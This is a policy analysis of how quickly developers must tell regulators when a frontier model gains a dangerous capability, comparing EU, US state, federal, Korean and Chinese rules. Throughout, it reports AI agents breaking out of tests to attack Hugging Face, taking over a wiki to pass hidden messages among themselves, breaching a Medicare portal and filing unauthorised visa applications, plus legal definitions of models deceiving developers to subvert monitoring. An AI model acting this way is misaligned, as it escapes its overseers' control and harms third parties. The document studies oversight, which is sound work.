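The EU AI Act's strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law firm Steptoe describes as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

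*Article 52*, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's website, requires the provider (the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name) to notify the Commission without delay. The provider must do so within two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met".

Developers of large models usually know well in advance whether a model will pass the threshold. According to *Recital 112*, an explanatory note to the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they can tell before a training run ends because they allocate computing resources before it starts. Steptoe reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, providers should estimate the total compute before they start a large run and notify the Commission if the estimate is above the threshold.

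Suppose a developer approves a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which will use compute at a constant rate for 100 days.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | The developer approves the run and knows that it will pass 10²⁵ operations |
| 15 February | The notice is due |
| 1 March | Training begins |
| 21 March | Total compute passes 10²⁵ operations |
| 9 June | Training ends |

The Commission learns of the model two weeks before training begins and 114 days before it ends. Even if the two-week notification period started only when total training compute passed 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the notice would be due on 4 April, with 66 days of training left.

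This notice doesn't mark D3, the day the regulator learns of the dangerous capability. It has to show that the model meets the condition, which an estimate of compute can do, and in February there is no model to test. If the model learns to carry out a network intrusion on 10 May, the Commission will have known about the run for 84 days without learning of that capability. According to the recital, the notice still lets the AI Office anticipate new models and lets providers engage with the office early, which matters most if a company plans to publish the weights.

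A developer may also have to notify the Commission about a model trained with less compute, because the legal condition is that the model has high-impact capabilities, and reaching the compute threshold only creates a presumption that it does. If a developer's own tests showed that a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations matched the capabilities of the most advanced models, the developer would have two weeks to notify the Commission. Of the requirements in the EU and state laws, this one comes closest to a deadline that starts with a test result during training.

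The notice would still rarely help with a halt. High-impact capabilities are defined by comparison with other models rather than by how dangerous they are, so the threshold rises as the most advanced models improve. Article 52 also requires only one notice per model, so a developer that notified the Commission in February does not have to notify it again when the model learns to hack in May.

Companies that modify someone else's model face a similar test. According to Steptoe, the guidelines suggest treating them as new providers if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10²⁵. But as the password-locked models showed, a modification could bring out a dangerous ability with far less compute than the threshold.

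### Contesting the classification

A provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. It must submit this argument with the notification, so contesting the classification doesn't delay notification. If the Commission finds the argument insufficiently supported, the model keeps its classification. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

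The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk without a notification, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It bases the decision on criteria in an annex to the Act, including the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. The power to designate helps when a developer fails to notify, but the Commission must first hear of the model from someone else, which is unlikely during training.

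A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but it must wait at least six months after the decision and give detailed reasons that have arisen since then. The Commission also publishes a list of models with systemic risk.

### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. It gives no number of days. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, supplies one for each kind of harm:

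| Harm | Time allowed for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A company gets longer to report a death than a breach, probably because a breach or a power failure can spread while the company investigates. After the initial report, signatories send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

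These deadlines start on the day the company learns that its model was involved, which can be well after the harm. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI identified its models as the attackers only after the victim had publicly disclosed the attack. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI.

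The code has one duty that a test result could trigger. Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it must give the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined that explanation, and a newly discovered capability could well do so. But the code allows a "reasonable" time for the update instead of a fixed number of days, and the duty doesn't cover a model in its first training run, because there is no report to update yet.

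The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Restriction, withdrawal and recall concern models on the market, so they are poorly suited to an unfinished one.

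### Incident reports in California, New York and Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws share a core template. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of the same trend.

All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. That is ten times the EU's threshold, so the model in the example above would require a notice to the Commission but fall outside the state laws. A company counts as a frontier developer as soon as it starts a run meant to exceed the threshold. But the laws define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with that much compute, so it is unclear whether an incident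 counts if it happens in the first quarter of a run of 4 × 10²⁶ operations, before the run passes the threshold.

The deadlines apply to a "critical safety incident", which the three laws define in almost identical terms. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the Californian law, gives four kinds:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals the model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
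- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves the term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury.
- The model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

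Only the last kind of incident can occur without harm to people or property, and it depends on what a model does, not just on what it can do. If a model carries out a complete network intrusion in a test, as instructed, no incident has occurred. In its findings, the legislature describes incident reports as a way for the government to respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge", but the law does not require a developer that discovers such a capability to file one.

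California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it, but doesn't define "discovering". The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (signed on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026) gives them 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning facts that establish a reasonable belief that it has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also allows 72 hours, but uses only the reasonable-belief test.

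A deadline's starting point can matter as much as its length. Suppose a model deceives its developer on 1 March. On 5 March, engineers find logs that make this probable, and on 15 March an investigation confirms it. The developer would have to notify New York and Illinois by 8 March. California's deadline would be 20 March if finding the logs counts as "discovering" the incident, or 30 March if discovery requires the investigation's confirmation.

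From January 2027, the shorter deadline will probably be the effective one for all developers. The leading developers are likely to fall under all three laws, and since the definitions match, an incident reportable in California will usually be reportable in New York within 72 hours. New York's office may pass reports on to other governments, so California could learn of an incident before its own deadline. However, New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) contrasts this restriction with California's wider reach.

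None of these deadlines starts when the incident occurs. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, but nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. Even if the tip had been a critical safety incident, a 72-hour limit would have shortened the delay by only a few days.

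All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must then notify whichever authority is appropriate for the incident, which may be a local police force with no AI specialists. That makes sense when people are in immediate danger, but the office that oversees frontier models may not learn of the incident until later.

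State penalties for breaking the reporting rules are small relative to these companies' revenue. New York and Illinois cap penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.6% of revenue, while the EU Act allows fines of up to 3%. Most frontier developers earn far more than $500 million, so the American penalty is a much smaller share of their revenue.

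### Regular summaries and release reports

Two other duties in the state laws could bring a capability to a regulator's attention before it causes harm.

Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Summaries are due every three months by default, so the state receives one about 45 days after the assessment on average. In the hypothetical case, staff recognised the capability on day 27. If the next summary were due on day 60, detection lag would be 60 days, compared with 41 when the developer sent a separate notice.

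California lets a developer choose another "reasonable schedule" and inform the state in writing. New York and Illinois require their offices to agree to the schedule, which makes it harder for a company to lengthen the interval. In all three states, a company has to summarise only the assessments it has made about internal use. A model still in training that nobody is using for work could therefore be left out of the summaries.

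The second duty requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must include the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments. If a model has spent months in training and internal use before release, the regulator may learn of a dangerous capability only when the public does.

Large developers must also publish a safety framework that defines the capability thresholds they use. In Illinois, this duty begins in 2028, along with annual independent audits. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that many of the law's obligations start that year, although the Act takes effect in January 2027. An auditor could discover that a developer had mishandled a threshold, but the developer has up to 30 days after receiving the audit report to send the state a redacted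 copy.

In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey compares the three laws and considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A deadline for reporting test results would fit that approach, since it wouldn't prescribe which tests to run. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53, also supports the law's reliance on disclosure. However, it argues that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

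Federal rules might eventually replace some of these reports. California can designate a federal reporting standard at least as strict as its own and let developers follow that instead, even if the federal standard doesn't require them to notify the state. California could therefore lose a direct source of information. New York has a similar provision but requires developers to send the state a copy of each report when they submit it to federal authorities.

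### Federal orders and commitments

The United States once had a federal reporting duty. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies developing, or intending to develop, very large models to report to the government on an ongoing basis. They had to share the results of safety tests and describe their training activities and how they protected the weights. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out that Illinois later adopted the order's main threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports, but it never finalised the rule, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

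Under quarterly reports, a regulator would have waited about 45 days on average for a test result, the same as under the state summaries. But unlike the state laws that followed it, the order covered models during development, even if nobody was using them internally, so it came closer to what a halt rule needs.

The Trump administration's approach relies more on voluntary commitments. In September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). Six companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Neither commitment sets a deadline for reporting a dangerous capability.

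In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website after a practice version failed to load. According to Hoefer, the White House's Super Intelligence Force then declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately. The task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. Until that process exists, "immediately" has no agreed starting point, and a developer could reasonably count from the incident, the first suspicion or the end of an investigation.

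A day after Michael's appointment, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. They define a control incident as one in which an AI agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls. This definition is much broader than the states' four kinds of incident because it includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company. The practices also cover near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. But an agent that shows a dangerous skill while staying within its instructions hasn't caused a control incident, so this definition wouldn't cover the intrusion test either.

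### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which was law as of 4 December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ in when the government would learn of a dangerous model.

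Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies partly on incident reports. A LessWrong post, *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, describes the July 2026 version, which Trahan has since revised. That version required developers to report four kinds of incident to the federal government within 72 hours. Three of them involved no harm: unauthorised access to the model weights, deception of the developer outside a test designed to elicit it, and loss of control. The post, whose author is not a lawyer, interprets "loss of control" as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment.

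If thieves copied a model's weights and no harm followed, the three state laws would not require an incident report. The July bill would have required one within 72 hours, and the EU code requires one within five days. None of these measures sets a deadline for reporting what the stolen model could do, although a regulator could ask once it knew of the theft.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. If the tests were good enough, the government would have the information it needs to stop a release. But the application might arrive months too late to enforce a rule on training, because a developer has no reason to seek approval until the model is nearly ready.

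The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which could shorten detection lag without a notification deadline. If the evaluators saw test results when the developer's staff did, D3 could fall on the same day as D2, or earlier if the evaluators recognised a capability first. The effect would depend on the evaluators' access to unreleased models. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

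### South Korea and China

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, which has been in force since January 2026, requires developers whose systems pass a compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and to submit the results to the science ministry. These results could alert the ministry to a dangerous capability, but the article sets no deadline for reporting one after it is discovered.

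China's main duties apply to services offered to the public. Providers of certain algorithm services must file details with the internet regulator within ten working days of starting the service, and generative AI services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment. Deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents are very short, in some cases one hour, but they apply only after an incident on a network. None of these rules would require a company to report a dangerous capability it found in an unreleased model.

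### Whether a test result can start the clock

Few duties to notify a regulator are triggered by a developer's own tests. For several, the trigger is an event specified in law, but the deadline runs from when the developer learns of it.

| Duty | Kind of clock | Can a developer's own test result start it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU notice under Article 52 | Compute or knowledge | Only if a model below 10²⁵ operations matches the most advanced ones |
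| EU incident reports | Incident and knowledge | No |
| First Model Report under the EU code | Deployment | No |
| Updates to a Model Report | Knowledge | Yes, but with no fixed number of days |
| State incident reports, including the 24-hour ones | Incident and knowledge | No |
| State summaries of internal-use risk | Calendar | No, though a summary may contain the result |
| State transparency reports | Deployment | No |
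| Illinois audits | Calendar | No |
| The 2023 federal order (revoked) | Compute, with calendar reports proposed | No, though developers had to share results |
| The White House task force's demand | Incident | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Incident | No |
| MONITOR Act | Deployment | No |
| South Korea's Article 32 | Compute | No, though developers submit their risk assessments |
| China's algorithm filings | Deployment | No |
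| China's cybersecurity reports | Incident | No |

No law in the table sets a fixed notification deadline that starts when a developer's test shows that a model in training has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold. The two weeks between D2 and D3 in the hypothetical case would therefore be the developer's choice. The developer could wait until the next quarterly summary, or until release, without missing a deadline.

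Legislators could fill the gap by adapting New York's wording to give developers 72 hours to notify the regulator after learning facts that establish a reasonable belief that a model has crossed a threshold in their published framework. In the hypothetical case, the developer ran the test on day 18. If the first scores arrived on day 20 and were strong enough to establish a reasonable belief, the notice would be due on day 23, and detection lag would fall from 41 days to 23. If the 72 hours began only once staff had repeated the tests and accepted the result, on day 27, the notice would be due on day 30.

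Starting the reporting period earlier would also produce more false alarms, because some surprising scores come from faulty tests. This seems tolerable if the first notice only alerts the regulator and doesn't automatically halt training. All three state laws already let developers amend an incident report when they learn more, and developers could be allowed to amend reports of test results in the same way.

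A company could adopt such a deadline without a new law. All three states require large developers to comply with their own published frameworks, and New York and Illinois explicitly penalise those that don't. If a company's framework promised to tell the state within 72 hours, that promise would therefore be enforceable, at least until the company removed it. The company could remove it just by publishing the change and a justification within 30 days.

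## Why can regulators still learn late?

A notification deadline starts only once a developer knows of something it must report, so it doesn't limit how long the developer takes to find out. Most deadlines also apply only to certain events and certain models. A regulator can therefore learn of a dangerous capability months after it emerges, even if the developer meets every deadline.

### Clocks that start with knowledge

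Suppose the law required developers to notify the regulator within 72 hours of recognising a dangerous capability. Two developers are each training a model, and both models acquire the capability on day 0, 60 days before training ends. The first developer tests on day 18, accepts the result on day 27 and must notify the regulator by day 30. The second tests only when training ends, on day 60. If it also needs nine days for analysis, its notice is due on day 72, after training has ended. Both developers comply with the law, but only the more careful one risks having its training halted.

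The same incentive applies to elicitation. A developer that sets a low token limit or skips fine-tuning gets lower scores, so it has less to report.

Developers do have other reasons to look for dangerous capabilities, since they need to know what a model can do to sell it and secure it. Some also disclose more than the law requires. Hoefer notes that Anthropic itself told the government about the 20 visa applications its model had filed.

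Even so, developers miss some of what their models do. In spring 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts, using the site to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that outside researchers found this, not OpenAI or the EU's AI Office. Late discovery explains only part of the delay, since Reuters established that OpenAI's leadership knew weeks before the company said anything.

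American health-privacy law reduces the incentive to avoid looking for breaches. Under the federal HIPAA rules, a breach of patient records counts as discovered on the first day that the hospital knew of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. Legislators could copy this wording, but it would be harder to apply to AI. An investigator can check later whether a hospital's access logs showed an intruder, whereas a capability may leave no trace until somebody designs a test for it. Evaluators also disagree about how much elicitation is enough. A requirement to test by a fixed date would be easier to enforce than a diligence standard.

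### Whose knowledge counts

The first person to see a sign of a dangerous capability may be an engineer fixing an outage, who has no reason to think about capability thresholds. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that OpenAI detected irregular activity among its agents in May, before they broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI patched the flaws and resumed training, which is a normal response to a software fault but did not stop the agents.

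The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the EU's code of practice requires companies to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Companies must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. The study finds that, of the code's measures on responsibility, the one setting out these four roles most needs clarification. A company could fill all four roles and still have no rule about how quickly an odd log entry must reach anyone in them.

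HIPAA also addresses this by treating a hospital as knowing whatever any member of its workforce knows, apart from the person who committed the breach. Suppose a technician sees a model complete an intrusion on day 19, and the risk team accepts the result on day 27. Under a similar rule for AI, a 72-hour deadline would probably expire on day 22 instead of day 30. The developer could argue that the technician knew the score but not what it meant, so the law would have to define which results count as knowledge.

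### What counts as an incident

The state laws' definitions of an incident do not cover a successful intrusion test, and the Hugging Face case showed that even a real attack may not qualify. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) finds that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition that California, New York and Illinois essentially share.

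State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024.

It is less settled whether the EU AI Act requires such incidents to be reported. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis published by Lawfare in October, conclude that OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta cite the analysis but are more doubtful that OpenAI's incident was reportable. The uncertainty arises because the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. The definition, as DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, lists the same harms as the code of practice's deadlines, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure, except for cybersecurity breaches.

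Fischer and Presta say the attack on Hugging Face arguably caused none of the listed harms. The Commission's guidance does count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

If models made a similar escape into another company's server and stopped before copying or damaging anything, they would have shown much the same skill, but the case for a mandatory report would be far weaker. The German wiki is a real example. OpenAI did file a report with the Commission, but The Next Web observes that there is no obvious reporting deadline when a model misbehaves without concrete consequences.

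A developer could also argue that the Act doesn't apply to its model yet. Article 55's duties begin when a model is placed on the market, according to The Next Web, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was never released. The Act also exempts research, testing and development of models not on the market. This exemption excludes real-world testing, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2026), but it is unclear whether it still applies when a model escapes from a test meant to be contained.

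Despite these arguments, the Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic in October, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission has since asked both companies how many incidents occurred, where the EU was affected and what they changed afterwards. But it could ask only because it already knew about some of the incidents. A developer that did not want to disclose a new incident would have a respectable legal argument for withholding it.

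GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. That would cover the imagined escape and probably the wiki, but not the successful test, because nothing went wrong in it.

One channel exists for reporting capabilities themselves, but it runs between companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and "capabilities of concern". The institute found the details of how the agreement is used unclear. If it works as intended, a developer's competitors could learn of a dangerous capability before any regulator does.

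### Models below the compute threshold

The three state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to train an equally capable model. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. The state laws would cover neither model, however dangerous.

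Improvements after training make the threshold even less reliable, because a count of training operations cannot reflect them. When AISI raised the token limit on its hacking tests, the time horizon of the best models grew sevenfold without any further training.

California's Department of Technology may advise legislators on redefining which developers SB 53 covers as technology changes, according to a State Assembly analysis. Legislators would still have to amend the law, which could take longer than a training run. The Commission can act faster by designating a model, once it knows that the model exists.

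### Who reads the notice

OpenAI also discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that the company waited a month to tell the government, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised. An email like that can satisfy a duty to notify without reaching anyone who could act on it.

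Regulators can still learn late if nobody on their staff has the time and knowledge to assess a notice when it arrives. The Next Web reported in July 2026 that the EU unit responsible for enforcing the rules on frontier models had 36 people. California's reports go to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also receives the summaries of risk from internal use.

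Suppose such an office can assess five notices a week and receives six. After half a year, 26 notices are waiting, and a new one takes more than five weeks to reach the front of the queue. If D3 is the day the notice arrives, those weeks count as response lag instead of detection lag, but training continues during them either way.

Sorting notices by urgency would help regulators see the most serious ones sooner. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Triage will get harder if California also receives the fuller incident reports that Carnegie wants, unless the office grows. Ranking notices by actual harm would also put a successful intrusion test near the bottom, because nobody has been hurt.

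A notice to one government may not reach another. SB 53 allows California to pass reports to federal and state agencies, but officials must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety, according to a copy of the law on Counsel Stack. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so outside researchers can't use that law to obtain reports that officials have overlooked.

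### Tests that governments run themselves

When a government runs the test itself, it sees the result without waiting for a notice, so D2 no longer has to come before D3. American and British officials knew before Fable 5's release that the model could hack, because they had helped test its safeguards. Government testing also avoids the legal arguments about what counts as an incident.

But governments face the same limits as other outside testers. Developers mostly grant access voluntarily, and often only shortly before release, which is too late for a halt rule.

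California may try to fix both problems. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations in November for mandatory independent testing through all stages of training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, which would shorten response lag too. The recommendations are not yet law, and the announcement doesn't specify how often anyone would test a model during training.

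### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) points out that nuclear power, banking and meat production already have comparable on-site inspections. In the first attempt in frontier AI, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, and found several that nobody had known about.

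After the Hugging Face attack, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI on the next assessment. They could not query the model involved or get direct access to the infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they left substantial analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited the investigation to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities weeks earlier, and the investigators agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. These limits excluded much of what a regulator would want to know about detection lag.

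Both companies have since made broader arrangements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

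An embedded evaluator may see a result on the same day as staff, but someone still has to tell the regulator. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. If the regulator relied on quarterly reports, it would learn of a result an average of 45 days after the evaluators did. In the hypothetical case, that puts D3 around day 72, compared with day 41 when the developer sent its own notice. A company might also legitimately redact a dangerous capability from a public report.

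Evaluators could shorten the delay if they had a right to contact the regulator immediately. Charnock and colleagues propose taking serious concerns to the company's board first, and to a government body if other mechanisms fail. That order suits disputes about monitoring practices, which the company can usually fix itself, but it is too slow for a halt rule because training continues while the board deliberates. Their minimum programme covers agent monitoring, security controls and alignment, so it would also need capability tests.

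### Whistleblowers

Employees can tell a regulator what their company has not disclosed, and California depends on them heavily. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, criticises California's law for having no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement relies on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law's specific protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a sign of a dangerous capability while fixing an outage may not qualify. The protections apply to disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people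 inside the company, but not to a private evaluator such as METR.

That distinction came up in practice in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust", said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

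The public evidence does not show who is right. But if staff now think they could be fired for talking to an evaluator, embedded evaluators will learn less, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

Whistleblowers can shorten only part of the delay. They can bring D3 forward once someone inside the company has recognised a capability, but they can't report one that nobody has found.

### Would faster notices be worse ones?

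Developers can object that shorter deadlines would swamp regulators with premature and incomplete notices. Experience with data-protection rules lends this some support. Since May 2018, organisations in the EU and the UK have had 72 hours to report many breaches of personal data. That September, James Dipple-Johnstone, then a deputy commissioner at the UK's data-protection regulator, said its phone line was getting about 500 calls a week. In roughly a third of them, the caller decided after talking to staff that the breach didn't need reporting. He also complained about incomplete reports.

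The same figures show that a short conversation can filter out many unnecessary notices. A regulator of frontier AI would also deal with only a few companies rather than every business in a country, although one company may run thousands of agents.

American nuclear plant operators must phone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within one, four or eight hours, depending on the event, then send a fuller written report within 60 days. They can retract the notification if further analysis shows that the event wasn't reportable. The rules also cover certain dangerous conditions that have not harmed anyone, which is close to what a duty to report AI capabilities would require. In 2000, the commission allowed more time for some of the calls and extended the deadline for written reports from 30 days to 60, partly to reduce the burden of reporting. Its experience supports quick notices for urgent matters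 and longer deadlines for everything else.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies of incident reporting in safety-critical industries and considers how mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels can work together.

The EU already uses staged notices for serious AI incidents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that a company may leave gaps in its first report, if it records what is missing, and fill them in later updates. A first notice of a dangerous capability could also be brief, giving only the model snapshot, the test, the score and whether training is continuing. The full report could follow once staff have repeated the test.

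This works only if regulators accept brief first notices. Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient, and a Commission spokesman said of incident reports in general that companies have to be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures they plan to take. That is reasonable to require in a final report, but if regulators require it in the first notice, developers will be tempted to finish investigating before they report anything. OpenAI finished its investigation first in Australia, and later admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

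GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours, which would give developers some legal protection for early and candid reports. American aviation has long had a safe harbour for pilots, who can usually avoid a penalty if they promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA programme. For AI, the protection could cover errors in the first notice without excusing a developer that kept training after sending it.

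## How long have the delays been in practice?

No public record gives all five dates for a real case. D0, the day the capability was present, is always missing, and the day a regulator first learned of it often is too. The intervals that can be measured range from about three weeks to about seven months, depending on the case and the starting date used.

### GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview

The longest interval, which is also the oldest, was for GPT-4. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and announced it on 14 March 2023, 195 to 225 days later. Microsoft had put the model into its Bing search engine in February, so some people used it for five weeks before they learned what it was.

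If the August version of GPT-4 had been able to do something dangerous, a regulator that relied on announcements would have learned of it more than six months later. This wasn't a detection lag in the strict sense, because no government had set a capability threshold for GPT-4 to cross. OpenAI also spent those months testing and adjusting the model, so the version it released to the public was different from the August one.

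In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview showed a clearly dangerous ability to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Early signs in training that the model will be very capable | Unknown |
| 24 February | Staff get an early version, after a 24-hour alignment review | 0 |
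| 26 March | News of the model leaks | 30 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model | 42 |
| 21 April | The US cyber agency CISA reportedly still has no access | 56 |

The count starts on 24 February, the first firm date, but this is a poor substitute for D0. Anthropic does not say when it saw the early signs or ran the tests that revealed the hacking ability. If the version that staff received in February could already exploit browsers, the public learned of the ability at least 42 days after it emerged. The delay was shorter if later training added the ability.

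The 24-hour review was the first of its kind at Anthropic. The company wanted assurance that the model would not damage internal systems, so the review covered the model's tendencies rather than its hacking ability. Still, it shows that people at Anthropic knew before 24 February that they probably had an unusually capable model. The developer seems to have recognised the capability early, at least in general terms, and the main uncertainty is when it told anyone else.

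Government organisations tested the model before the announcement. The outside tests covered hacking, loss of control, manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Anthropic does not name the organisations or say when they started testing. At least one government body therefore knew by 7 April, and perhaps weeks earlier. The dates when American, British and EU authorities were first briefed do not appear to be public.

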